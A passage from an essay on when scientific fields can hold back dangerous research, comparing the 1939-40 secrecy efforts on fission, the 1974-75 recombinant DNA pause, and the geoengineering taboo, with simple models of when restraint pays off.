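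Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft quickly backed the plan in Britain, and they expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Bohr doubted that it would work but went along. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, Maurice Goldhaber at Illinois, and John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, also went along. Only the French had not agreed.

Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because Science Service, a news agency, had already told the American press about work by Richard Roberts at the Carnegie Institution. Szilard answered that Roberts had seen only delayed neutrons, which come out some seconds after a split and were harmless, and that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now. On 7 April his group sent *Nature* an estimate of between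 three and four neutrons per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

That left George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, to decide about the American papers. He released them, partly because Rabi had mistakenly concluded that the secret was out after finding that Goldhaber, in Illinois, already knew the results. Goldhaber had heard them from Szilard and had promised to keep quiet.

The French estimate appeared on 22 April, and two days later the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of an explosive. Another German physicist had already written to the education ministry, which held a conference on 29 April where participants decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. British physicists alerted their own government the same week. According to Badash and colleagues, the French paper, which Szilard had tried to stop, spurred the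 Germans to act.

### A field of about thirty laboratories, or of two

Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, reviewed the whole literature on fission in January 1940. Ptak (2013) reprints his references in *Louis Turner’s Review of Published Work on Nuclear Fission, 1934-1940*. Of the 133 entries, 104 date from 1939, and these cover 109 papers because a few entries combine several. About 115 people wrote those papers, roughly the size of one of Price's invisible colleges.

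Linking researchers who co-wrote a paper in 1939, as Bettencourt and colleagues did for other fields, gives nearly fifty clusters. The largest, at Columbia, has 13 people. Several clusters worked in the same place (six were at Berkeley), so there were fewer active laboratories, perhaps thirty. These were in at least nine countries, including Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union. Turner may have missed some papers, so the true totals are probably a little higher.

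For Szilard's purpose, though, the field was tiny. Physicists had to distinguish the few neutrons that fission produces from the many that had caused it. This took ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. According to Weart, only groups in Paris and at Columbia were doing this kind of experiment in early 1939. Entry depended more on skill and interest than on money, since Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium with it, and saw the neutrons in an afternoon.

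An agreement between two groups could hardly be smaller, and it still failed.

### Why the French published

Joliot's team did not think a bomb was close. Physicists then pictured a bomb as tons of natural uranium. Nobody had seriously considered separating a useful amount of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, and nobody had yet made plutonium. The team thought industrial nuclear power was much nearer, and that they might struggle to get money for it if somebody else published first. So three months after fission was discovered, they already had something like a commercial interest in publishing first.

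The French also doubted that others would keep the agreement. As far as they knew, its backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. The only letter the French had from a leading figure there was Fermi's, and it strongly suggested that he would publish. Weart thinks that a letter from Fermi or Bohr about the scheme might have made it more plausible. Science Service made things worse by wrongly reporting that the French discovery only confirmed what Roberts had found. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter that an American sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. The French cable fits Weart's account better, but in both accounts the French thought that the Americans were already publishing.

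This is the stag hunt from Carlsmith's essay, in which each side will hold back only if it expects the other to. Later in April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he certainly supported an agreement in principle, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. People explaining a refusal tend to be polite, so he may have overstated how close he came to accepting. Still, Szilard had most of the cooperation Joliot wanted but didn't convince him of that in time.

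However, Szilard's plan could never have fully met Joliot's condition, because it deliberately left out the dictatorships, and Hahn and Strassmann worked in Berlin. Fission may never have had a restraint window, because some of the ablest people were on the side that the others feared. Szilard wanted secrecy from a rival, which can be useful even when it is incomplete, because it could slow the Germans down without committing them to restraint.

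### The second attempt

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans mostly kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to start a chain reaction in uranium and carbon, and asked the journal not to print it yet. Tate, the editor, and Mitchell, the publications manager, agreed informally by letter to hold it until he released it. Szilard also suggested to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's new uranium committee, that young physicists should get extra pay for holding back papers, because they were giving up a chance to make their names. Briggs's committee did little. At one of its meetings in late April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

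Szilard and his friends were by now stopping papers one at a time. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite, a form of carbon, as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down so that they cause more fission. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the number secret, but he complied when Pegram, who had changed his mind since 1939, asked too. German physicists later measured the absorption themselves and wrongly found it substantial. They gave up on carbon and tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart cautiously suggests that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

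In late May Turner, who had written the review, sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that would itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. He agreed to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the first step on Turner's route. They hadn't connected their work with the fission problem. Restraint can fail in this way even if researchers promise to hold back dangerous results, because they may not recognise that a result is dangerous.

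To catch such papers, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about the beginning of June. Breit chaired the subcommittee on uranium and wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. He mailed the doubtful ones to the other members, who included Pegram and Eugene Wigner, and told the editors which to hold. Authors could expect their work to be printed eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

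Within a few weeks, according to Weart, the committee controlled all American publication on fission. Smyth congratulated the country's scientists on their "complete cooperation" with the purely voluntary arrangement. The *Physical Review* did not publish the withheld papers until 1946 (APS News, 2024).

### What had changed in a year

The field was older and larger in June 1940 than in February 1939, so neither youth nor size can explain why it held back only at the later date. The most obvious change was the war. German troops were pursuing the remnants of the French army when Breit wrote to the editors. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told him that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that they were now "essentially on a war basis".

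The physicists' evidence also improved. In early 1939 they were arguing about a 10% chance of a chain reaction. By the spring of 1940 they knew that carbon would work as a moderator, and Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain had calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, better evidence makes a large group safer.

Breit's scheme also needed fewer people to act. Szilard had tried to persuade each group separately, and one refusal ended his plan, whereas Breit went to the editors. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, so he could stop a paper whose authors had never heard of the agreement. An author could still send work abroad or talk to a reporter, but the default was now to wait rather than publish.

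The agreement also covered less, since it applied only to American journals. War had already silenced the French and British, so Breit did not need a promise from the French, and he had no hope of one from the Germans. A national agreement is easier to achieve than the international one Szilard had wanted, so its success is weaker evidence about what scientists can do across borders.

It is also hard to tell how much of the restraint was voluntary. Smyth notes that most American physicists were soon busy with war work, so few papers reached the committee. From June 1942 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, controlled information, materials and staff. The voluntary scheme therefore operated more or less on its own for about two years.

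Withholding fission papers also alerted Soviet physicists. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, Igor Kurchatov and others noticed that such papers had become scarcer in the *Physical Review*. They took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible and pressed Moscow harder to take it seriously. The silence was easy to notice because the field had already published 109 papers in a year. A field that had never published much could have fallen silent without attracting attention, so in this respect, at least, Szilard was right to want an early start.

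Weart concludes that "late may be far better than never". That seems right for fission, because the bomb depended on several secrets. The one about neutrons got out in the spring of 1939, but a year later physicists could still protect those about carbon and plutonium.

### Recombinant DNA becomes easy

Biologists had longer to talk before they had to decide anything. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, heard that Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack told Berg he was alarmed. Berg was indignant but postponed the experiment. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) reports that Pollack and a colleague also drafted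 a public warning but never sent it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that Berg spoke about his work at a meeting in Sicily that summer, where some eighty people stayed up discussing the hazards of genetic engineering over beer. In January 1973 nearly 100 scientists met at Asilomar to discuss laboratory safety, two years before the famous conference there.

At first the technique itself kept numbers down. In 1972 Berg's group joined DNA from a bacterial virus and from *E. coli* to the DNA of SV40, but they had to purify the DNA and work through a series of temperamental enzymes. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a much simpler way:

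1. They took a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its own chromosome.
2. They cut it open with an enzyme that recognises one short sequence of DNA and leaves overhanging ends.
3. They cut the DNA they wanted to add with the same enzyme. Its ends then matched those of the plasmid, and the pieces could join into a larger ring.
4. They put the ring into *E. coli*, which copied it every time the cells divided.
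5. The plasmid carried a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, so they could use the antibiotic to kill every cell that had not taken it up.

Anyone who could grow bacteria could now copy a chosen piece of DNA in bulk, if they had the right plasmids and enzymes. Berg said in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) that the method "made it possible for anybody to do anything", and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, thought a child could master it. Both were exaggerating, because people still had to get the materials, and many telephoned Berg to ask for them. When he asked what they planned to do, he often heard about "some kind of horror experiment" whose risks the caller hadn't considered.

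Even Berg's own student, John Morrow, worked with Cohen and Boyer without telling him, and they copied genes from an African frog in *E. coli*. Nobody had yet agreed to hold back, so this broke no agreement, but it shows that a small and friendly field gives little protection when an experiment is easy and exciting.

### What the biologists gave up

In the summer of 1973, participants at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and its president turned to Berg. A small group met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. On 26 July, Berg and ten others, including Watson, Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

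They asked scientists to put off two types of experiment, which Yi and *Trust in Science* both describe:

- Making new plasmids that can copy themselves and carry genes for bacterial toxins, or genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that don't already have that resistance.
- Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself, such as the DNA of bacterial viruses.

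The signatories asked only that nobody lightly undertake experiments joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, like Morrow's with frog DNA. Their request was much narrower than the halt to all recombinant DNA research that accounts of the pause often describe, though some laboratories may have treated it as a full halt. Some people still gave up work they cared about, including David Baltimore, one of the signatories, who set aside experiments on polio.

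More than 140 scientists from 16 countries came to Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They didn't agree easily. Watson, who by then called himself a "jackass" for having signed the letter, wanted to end the pause with or without guidelines. Philip Abelson, who had published the neptunium paper in 1940 and now edited *Science*, worried that the debate would alarm the public and lead to harmful restrictions. On the last night, several lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident, and Berg recalled that they "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers wrote their recommendations overnight, and nearly everyone accepted them in the morning.

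They replaced the pause with conditions. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles behind them: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment and match the strength of the containment to the estimated risk. A committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of this research, adopted interim rules the next day, and the full guidelines followed in the summer of 1976.

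According to the National Library of Medicine, the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical level of containment, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. P1 meant ordinary good practice, P3 meant keeping the whole laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings, and P4 meant airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut. For EK2, researchers had to use a weakened strain, with about one cell in 100 million expected to survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, they also had to check the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. Researchers could therefore do most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. Within a few years, the biologists concluded from experience that the dangers were small, and the guidelines could be changed.

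### What held the pause together

Berg's group had a great advantage over Szilard because the people most likely to break the agreement, Cohen and Boyer, had signed the letter. They had invented the method and stood to gain most from using it. Biologists who kept to the agreement did not have to worry that the leaders of the field were pressing ahead with the work, whereas Joliot had that worry about Fermi.

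The pause also required little sacrifice from researchers, since it covered only two types of experiment and would end within months. Watson had suggested the conference partly to limit the delay. Szilard, by contrast, had asked physicists to wait until everybody was certain that no harm would follow, which could have taken years.

Peer pressure and the promise of a short wait probably did more than NIH funding to sustain the seven-month recombinant DNA pause, when there were no NIH rules to break. Historians often credit the funding, and the National Library of Medicine notes that the NIH paid for the vast majority of projects and could withhold support. Biologists may have kept that in mind, and they were used to taking guidance from NIH committees. But funding better explains why restraint lasted after the meeting, when newcomers who had never signed or attended anything still needed grants.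 Fission research in 1939 had no such funder. Szilard, for example, relied on a loan from an inventor friend, which no agency could withdraw.

Fear of outside regulation probably helped as well. Many at Asilomar wanted to show that scientists could regulate themselves before others did. Their efforts did not fully prevent outside regulation. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, voted for a three-month moratorium of its own, and then passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal guidelines by adding a biohazards committee and regular inspections. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, though none became law.

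Commercial interest was growing too. Yi traces it to 1969, when Peter Lobban, a Stanford student, proposed using bacteria to make human hormones. Morrow's frog experiment made the idea look practical. Berg and Morrow knew before the Asilomar meeting that Stanford was seeking a patent on the technique. The pause made it harder to settle who had invented what, because it had stopped some people's experiments and not others'. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control how people used the technique and keep them safe. Szilard had used a patent similarly in the 1930s, when he assigned his chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he received nothing for it, while Stanford meant to license the technique. Yi sees little sign that the patent made anybody safer, given the breach during the race to clone insulin.

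Both fields attracted commercial interest very early. The French researchers hoped for nuclear power and published their results. Cohen held back for seven months even though his university hoped for licence fees. Commercial hopes alone therefore did not decide whether researchers held back. Berg's later view that restraint is too late once companies dominate a field may still be right, since no company yet dominated either one.

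### The cases side by side

| | Fission, spring 1939 | Fission, summer 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the field | 2 to 4 months | About 18 months | 2 years after Berg's hybrid DNA, 1 after Cohen and Boyer's method |
| Number of groups | 2 on the key experiment | Perhaps 30 laboratories worldwide by the end of 1939; scheme covered American journals only | No reliable count; over 140 scientists at Asilomar |
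| Hold-outs | Joliot's group | None known once screening began | None known during the pause |
| Main funder | None in common | None in common at first, then the US government | NIH |
| Rivalry between states | Strong, with war close | War in Europe | No known part in the agreement |
| What people held back | Publication | Publication | Two types of experiment |
| Length asked for | Until nobody feared harm | No fixed end; in practice until 1946 | Until a conference seven months later |
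| Result | Collapsed within weeks | Held, with the state soon taking over | Held, then became NIH rules |

Rivalry between states gave Szilard his reason for secrecy in 1939, but it also meant that no agreement could include everyone. In 1940 the war made American physicists willing to accept censorship they had found repugnant a year before. The biologists of 1974 had no enemy to hide from, so they could invite people from 16 countries and hold the whole discussion in front of journalists. If they had believed that a hostile government was close to a weapon, they might have found it much harder to stop experimenting, even if they were more willing to stop publishing.

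### What two cases can say about size

The cases show that small numbers don't guarantee restraint. Two groups failed to agree even though they had friends in common and an intermediary who knew both. Within fifteen months, far more physicists were working in the field, yet they managed to hold back. This comparison is more useful than the one between physics and biology because the subject and most of the people were the same. It suggests that when a field has between two groups and a hundred or so authors, other things can matter more than numbers: how real the danger seems, whether the groups trust each other, and whether somebody controls a point that most of the work has to pass through.

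These three attempts can't show that size is unimportant, because every field involved was small by modern standards. None of them tested whether restraint fails in a field of, say, ten thousand researchers, as the idea of a restraint window implies. The attempts also differ in at least seven ways, and with only three cases, anyone can pick a favourite explanation and find that it fits.

The perfect record of 1974–75, which made Asilomar famous, proves little, because an agreement that was almost certain to fail in the long run could easily have produced it. If 100 laboratories could have done the forbidden experiments and each had a 1% chance per year of breaking the agreement, the survival formula gives a 56% chance of getting through seven months without a breach, but only a 0.7% chance of getting through five years.

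The number of gatekeepers may matter more than the number of researchers. Breit needed the cooperation of only a few editors, and the NIH could act alone. A field can double in size without adding a journal or funding agency, and as long as newcomers depend on the same gatekeepers, growth weakens restraint less than the simple formula implies. Restraint becomes harder when newcomers can bypass them. Privately funded companies did not need NIH grants, though fear of protests mostly led them to comply anyway. Breit's committee had no control over German physicists, who could do without the *Physical Review*, so it could only withhold information from them.

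## Is enough known early to decide what to restrain?

Journal editors and funding agencies can hold back a growing field only if they know what to stop. Researchers can reach an agreement most easily while their field is small, but they also know least about the danger then. In early 1939 Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and in 1974 Berg's group was worrying about experiments that hardly anyone had tried.

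### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people can still control a technology while it is new, but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

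Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution they would cause. Today people can measure the pollution, but cars are hard to change because so much else has come to depend on them, which Collingridge called *entrenchment*.

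A restraint window closes when research spreads among many groups, which can happen long before the technology is entrenched. By the end of 1939, physicists in many countries were working on fission, but no power station relied on it. So researchers may lose the chance to agree among themselves decades before the kind of control Collingridge described becomes difficult. Governments may still be able to act after researchers have lost that chance.

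Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless. He recommended decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to undo. That meant keeping several options open and preferring technologies with small units, short lead times and low fixed costs. His examples of what to avoid included nuclear power and the American space shuttle.

Collingridge's advice fits awkwardly with the idea of a restraint window. Each owner of a small, cheap device can easily give it up, but such devices spread to so many owners that no agreement can cover them all. He warned against things like a ten-billion-dollar machine because nobody wants to scrap them, yet only a few people have to agree on how to use such a machine.

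Croy's main objection is that keeping a decision correctable costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend without predicting the harm. If nobody in 1908 could foresee that cars would pollute the air, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring that pollution either. Some mistakes are also too trivial to be worth catching. Collingridge's remedy therefore depends on the predictions he says nobody can make. Croy argues that someone in complete ignorance might as well choose at random.

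But people usually know something about a technology's effects early on. Croy points out that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the first cars. This weakens both the dilemma and the remedy, because there may be a middle period when the evidence is good enough to decide what to restrain and the group is still small enough to hold back. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) notes that Collingridge never precisely defines "early" and "late", so his account doesn't help anyone find that period.

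A new technology may also do harm in familiar ways. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that most of the past forty years' successes in controlling environmental and safety risks involved familiar kinds of harm. Biologists in 1974 didn't know how dangerous their altered bacteria would be, but they knew what bacterial toxins and tumour viruses do. That was enough for Berg's group to choose two types of experiment to restrain and leave the rest mostly unrestricted. The hardest cases have been those where a technology did harm in a new way. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, were already in large-scale use when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer.

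A high barrier to entry can give researchers time to gather evidence about a risk. Some physicists worried that new particle colliders at Brookhaven, on Long Island, and at CERN, near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Parson notes that nobody needed a moratorium, because only those two facilities could run the experiments and engineers were still building them. Experts had years to study the risk, and no rival with a cheaper machine could have run the experiments first.

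### What each mistake costs

A group can go wrong by restraining safe work or by waiting too long to restrain dangerous work.

| | The danger is real | The danger is imaginary |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain early** | People avoid the harm but give up some benefits | **Error:** people lose the benefits of safe work, and perhaps the research that would have shown it was safe |
| **Wait for evidence** | **Error:** the evidence arrives after the ability has spread, and the harm may be irreversible | The work goes ahead and nobody loses much |

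Szilard feared that physicists would wait too long. Watson, who regretted signing the 1974 letter, came to think that biologists had held back safe work.

Suppose a danger has probability p of being real and would do damage D if it were, while restraining safe work would forgo benefits worth C. If early restraint always works and waiting is always too late, the expected loss is (1 − p)C from restraint and pD from waiting. Restraint is then the better choice when p is greater than C/(C + D). If D is 100 times C, the threshold is about 1%, and Fermi's 10% was more than enough to justify restraint.

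Collingridge would object that nobody knows p, C or D early on. That is a fair objection to any precise figure, but a group that decides to wait is also guessing these values.

### The geoengineering taboo

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. In the most studied method, people would release reflective sulphate particles into the stratosphere. Herzog and Parson note in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (2016) that some methods could cool the planet within a year or so but would not stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans. Korzekwa puts the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefits at perhaps a thousand times as much.

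Scientists published the first papers on the idea in the 1960s, but little research followed for about forty years. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, says in O'Callaghan's *'It's extremely controversial'* (2026) that the subject was "pretty taboo for a long time". People typically saw the idea as a way to deter emissions cuts. The taboo was therefore partly about a political danger that laboratory safety rules could not have addressed.

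This restraint involved no agreement, and nobody had listed the forbidden experiments, set an end date or said what evidence would settle the matter. The taboo gave way after Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an article on stratospheric sulphur in 2006. *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification* (Lawrence and Crutzen, 2017) dates the change to the mid-2000s, and particularly to the special section of the journal *Climatic Change* that Crutzen's article led.

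Korzekwa reports that the number of papers on the topic rose more than 20-fold within two years. He cites *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* (2014), for which Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues searched a large database of scientific publications. They found 16 publications on solar methods from 1990 to 2007, then 15 in 2008 alone and 49 in 2013.

The text by Oldham and colleagues doesn't mention a twentyfold rise, and the factor depends heavily on the starting point. The total for 2008 is about 17 times the yearly average for 1990–2007. Leaving out 2006 and 2007 would lower that average and could push the factor above 20. But Oldham and colleagues also mention two articles from 2006, Crutzen's and one by Tom Wigley, and compared with that year the rise was at most about sevenfold. The field clearly grew rapidly, but with numbers this small, an increase of a dozen papers can give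 very different multiples depending on the baseline.

Crutzen's article probably wasn't the only cause. Publications on climate engineering jumped from 21 in 2007 to 72 in 2008, and most of the increase was in work on removing carbon dioxide from the air, which wasn't the subject of his article. Campaigners and governments were also paying more attention by then. A second count, by Belter and Seidel (2013), confirms the timing, because more than half of the climate engineering articles they found from 1988 to 2011 had appeared since 2008.

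By 2013 Oldham and colleagues could count 401 authors on solar methods, at about 148 organisations in 26 countries. Restoring the taboo would have meant persuading far more people than in 2005. This fits the argument for a restraint window quite well, except that the taboo broke while the field was still tiny. One eminent scientist seems to have been enough to start the change, and the field grew afterwards.

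### Did the taboo hide the evidence?

Opponents of geoengineering experiments often say that nobody has shown the technique to be safe. Korzekwa replies that the evidence is missing because people have opposed the research, even at small scales. If he is right, opponents could cite the missing evidence as a reason for restraint indefinitely, because restraint prevents the research that could provide it.

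Herzog and Parson describe a few small outdoor experiments that went ahead through some combination of private money, unclear rules and concealment. These experiments taught scientists little and mainly provoked opposition. A taboo that keeps out careful researchers with public funding may leave the field to people who care less about permission.

But scientists learned a lot without outdoor experiments. Within a few years of Crutzen's article, computer simulations had examined the effects on rainfall and on the ozone layer over the poles. A 2010 study suggested that regions would respond so differently that countries might struggle to agree on how much cooling they wanted. The taboo had also delayed these simulations, even though they can't disturb the stratosphere. Banning large releases while encouraging simulations would have avoided much of the problem.

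Ending the taboo didn't settle the question either. Twenty years after Crutzen's article, Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that nobody can say whether the world could ever use stratospheric particles responsibly. Gruener mostly blames a lack of organisation, because teams and funders each pursue their own questions, and proposes 45 research activities chosen by working backwards from the decision about whether to use the particles. Kushnir (2026) argues in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that any decision would also need better measurement tools. A longer period of open research might have helped, but progress has been slow since 2006, so it is hard to blame the taboo for all of today's ignorance.

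Meanwhile the field has attracted companies. Stardust, a start-up that wants governments as customers, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). In November 2026 researchers, advocates and funders met behind closed doors in Iceland (Heatmap, 2026, *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*). Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, thinks that states and companies increasingly want a strategic edge from these technologies, while governance lags behind. Public agencies such as the US National Science Foundation paid for most of the early research and could have attached conditions to it, but they have no such funding leverage over a company with private investors.

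Still, far more people can study geoengineering than can carry it out. Anyone with a climate model can write a paper, but cooling the planet would cost billions of dollars a year. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. The window for restraining research has probably closed, but the window for restraining large-scale use may stay open for as long as only a few governments could afford it. The research since 2006 is useful for restraining use, because those governments will have better evidence than anyone had under the taboo.

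### When the danger turns out to be small

The 1976 guidelines for recombinant DNA research included a provision for amending them as researchers gained experience, according to the National Library of Medicine. Herzog and Parson write that the NIH chose guidelines over binding regulations partly to keep this flexibility. It began revising them within months, as evidence grew that the scientists at Asilomar had overestimated the risks. Researchers have since done millions of experiments without a hazardous incident.

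Biologists gave up experiments to avoid a danger that turned out to be mostly imaginary. That could count against the pause, but they didn't know it at the time, and a decision can be sensible even if the feared accident would never have happened. The mistake also did little harm, because the pause was short and narrow. It might have done more harm if Congress had written the first guesses about risk into law.

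The pause gave biologists time to design rules under which they could learn without taking the full risk. It produced hardly any evidence of safety itself; that came afterwards, when they did the experiments under containment. Designing such rules is close to what Collingridge advised, and it is the main difference from the geoengineering taboo, which offered no safer way to learn.

Parson cautions that when experts know very little about a catastrophic risk, their assessment may be closer to a ritual than to a reason for confidence, and a good outcome may be luck. For ordinary recombinant DNA work, millions of safe experiments now make luck an unlikely explanation. But nobody had those results in 1975, when the scientists at Asilomar voted to resume the work.

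### Restraint with an end date

The recombinant DNA case suggests a reply to Collingridge. People can restrain work early, on weak evidence, if the restraint is narrow, has conditions for ending it and expires unless renewed. Herzog and Parson studied twelve moratoria and reached a similar view about those meant to manage risk. Such a moratorium must cover the risky activity without blocking the research needed to assess it, and the conditions for ending it must be strict enough for people to trust the decision to resume.

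Temporary restraint doesn't always stay temporary. In 1974 the US Congress suspended funding for research on living embryos and fetuses for four months. The government lifted the moratorium in 1975, but required an ethics board to review each proposal. In 1980 the board's charter and funding ran out, and nobody renewed them. With no board to approve proposals, the review requirement worked as a ban, and in 1985 Congress made the ban explicit. The 1982 pause in commercial whaling was supposed to last until scientists had assessed whale stocks, but it also became a ban in practice, as Just Security's *Why a Global "Moratorium" on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* points out.

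Many supporters of those two moratoria thought the work was wrong in itself, so evidence about risk could hardly have satisfied them. An end date works best when everyone objects only to the danger. Geoengineering is a mixed case, because some opponents want more evidence and others never want it done.

A fixed expiry date would have prevented the embryo problem, because the restriction would have ended even though the board was missing. But the date may arrive before the evidence does. Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of being real and would do 100 units of damage. A lasting ban does 1 unit of damage if the work turns out to be safe, and a short pause does 0.05. If evidence arrives during the pause, people act on it correctly, and if it doesn't, they go ahead with the work.

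| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No restraint | 5.00 |
| Lasting ban that everyone keeps | 0.95 |
| Short pause, 10% chance that evidence arrives in time | 4.55 |
| Short pause, 90% chance that evidence arrives in time | 0.55 |

With these invented numbers, the pause is better than the ban only if the evidence has at least an 82% chance of arriving in time. A pause in which people learn nothing is hardly better than no restraint. The ban looks better here than it would in practice, since few bans last forever. Even so, the calculation shows that an end date solves only half of Collingridge's problem, because it limits the losses from needless restraint but doesn't produce any knowledge about the danger.

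Members could renew the pause if the evidence is late, but they might have to persuade a much larger field. If ten laboratories agree to a five-year pause and the number of laboratories doubles every two years, there will be about 57 to persuade when the pause ends. A pause that continues until its conditions are met avoids this problem but could last for decades, as the whaling ban has. The founders have to decide whether research will resume by default at the deadline before they know whether resuming too early would be worse than pausing too long.

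Narrow restraint also has a weakness, because researchers can find ways around it. After Dolly the cloned sheep was born, several American scientific societies adopted five-year moratoria on using the same method to clone people. Some states and countries passed laws against cloning, and researchers then developed techniques that the narrower laws didn't cover. Rules that target the feared outcome instead of the current method would help, but early on people may not know all the outcomes they should fear.

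For geoengineering, Just Security's article opposes a negotiated moratorium on use and prefers a looser norm that large-scale use is premature. Researchers could add their own limits, such as refusing to run irreversible experiments or ones that would change the Earth's temperature by more than a set amount. These limits would let evidence accumulate, but they would mainly bind people who were already inclined to be careful. The article acknowledges that a moratorium would have the same problem.

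How much a group can learn while it holds back depends on what it restrains. Szilard's 1939 plan restrained only publication, so the physicists who joined could have discovered how dangerous fission was without telling everyone else. They would have faced a much milder form of Collingridge's dilemma. Learning is harder under a ban on experiments, unless a simulation, a weakened organism or a very small trial can replace the dangerous work.

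## Can a new subfield have a window of its own?

Biology already employed many thousands of people in 1974, but Paul Berg's group had to reach only the few who were joining DNA from different organisms. Their work was a subfield with its own growth curve. So a field's size doesn't rule out restraint in one of its branches. If that is true in general, researchers get more than one chance to hold back, because large fields keep producing small new branches. (Training frontier AI models may be one of them.)

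The objection is that a new subfield can grow much faster than an isolated young field. Its parent field supplies trained people, instruments and grants, so newcomers can join within months. Nanotube research, for instance, began with hundreds of people ready to contribute.

The survival formula suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose a branch starts with two laboratories and doubles every year because its parent field supports it, while an isolated field starts with ten laboratories and doubles every two years. Each laboratory has a 1% chance per year of breaching its field's agreement. The branch's agreement then has a 41% chance of lasting five years, against 26% for the isolated field's. But because the branch grows faster, its advantage disappears after a little over six years, when both agreements have about a 10% chance of having survived. From then on, the branch's agreement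 is less likely to have survived.

The starting number also depends on how far the branch is from what people in the parent field can already do. If the founding result supplies the last step needed, everyone who can already do the other steps can use it at once, and the branch starts out large. If many hard steps remain, the parent field's researchers have only a modest head start. Three recent cases in biology differ greatly in this respect.

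### Bird flu researchers stop for a year

In 2011 the public learned that two groups had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which laboratories use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. Critics warned that an escaped virus might start a deadly pandemic, according to NPR's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013).

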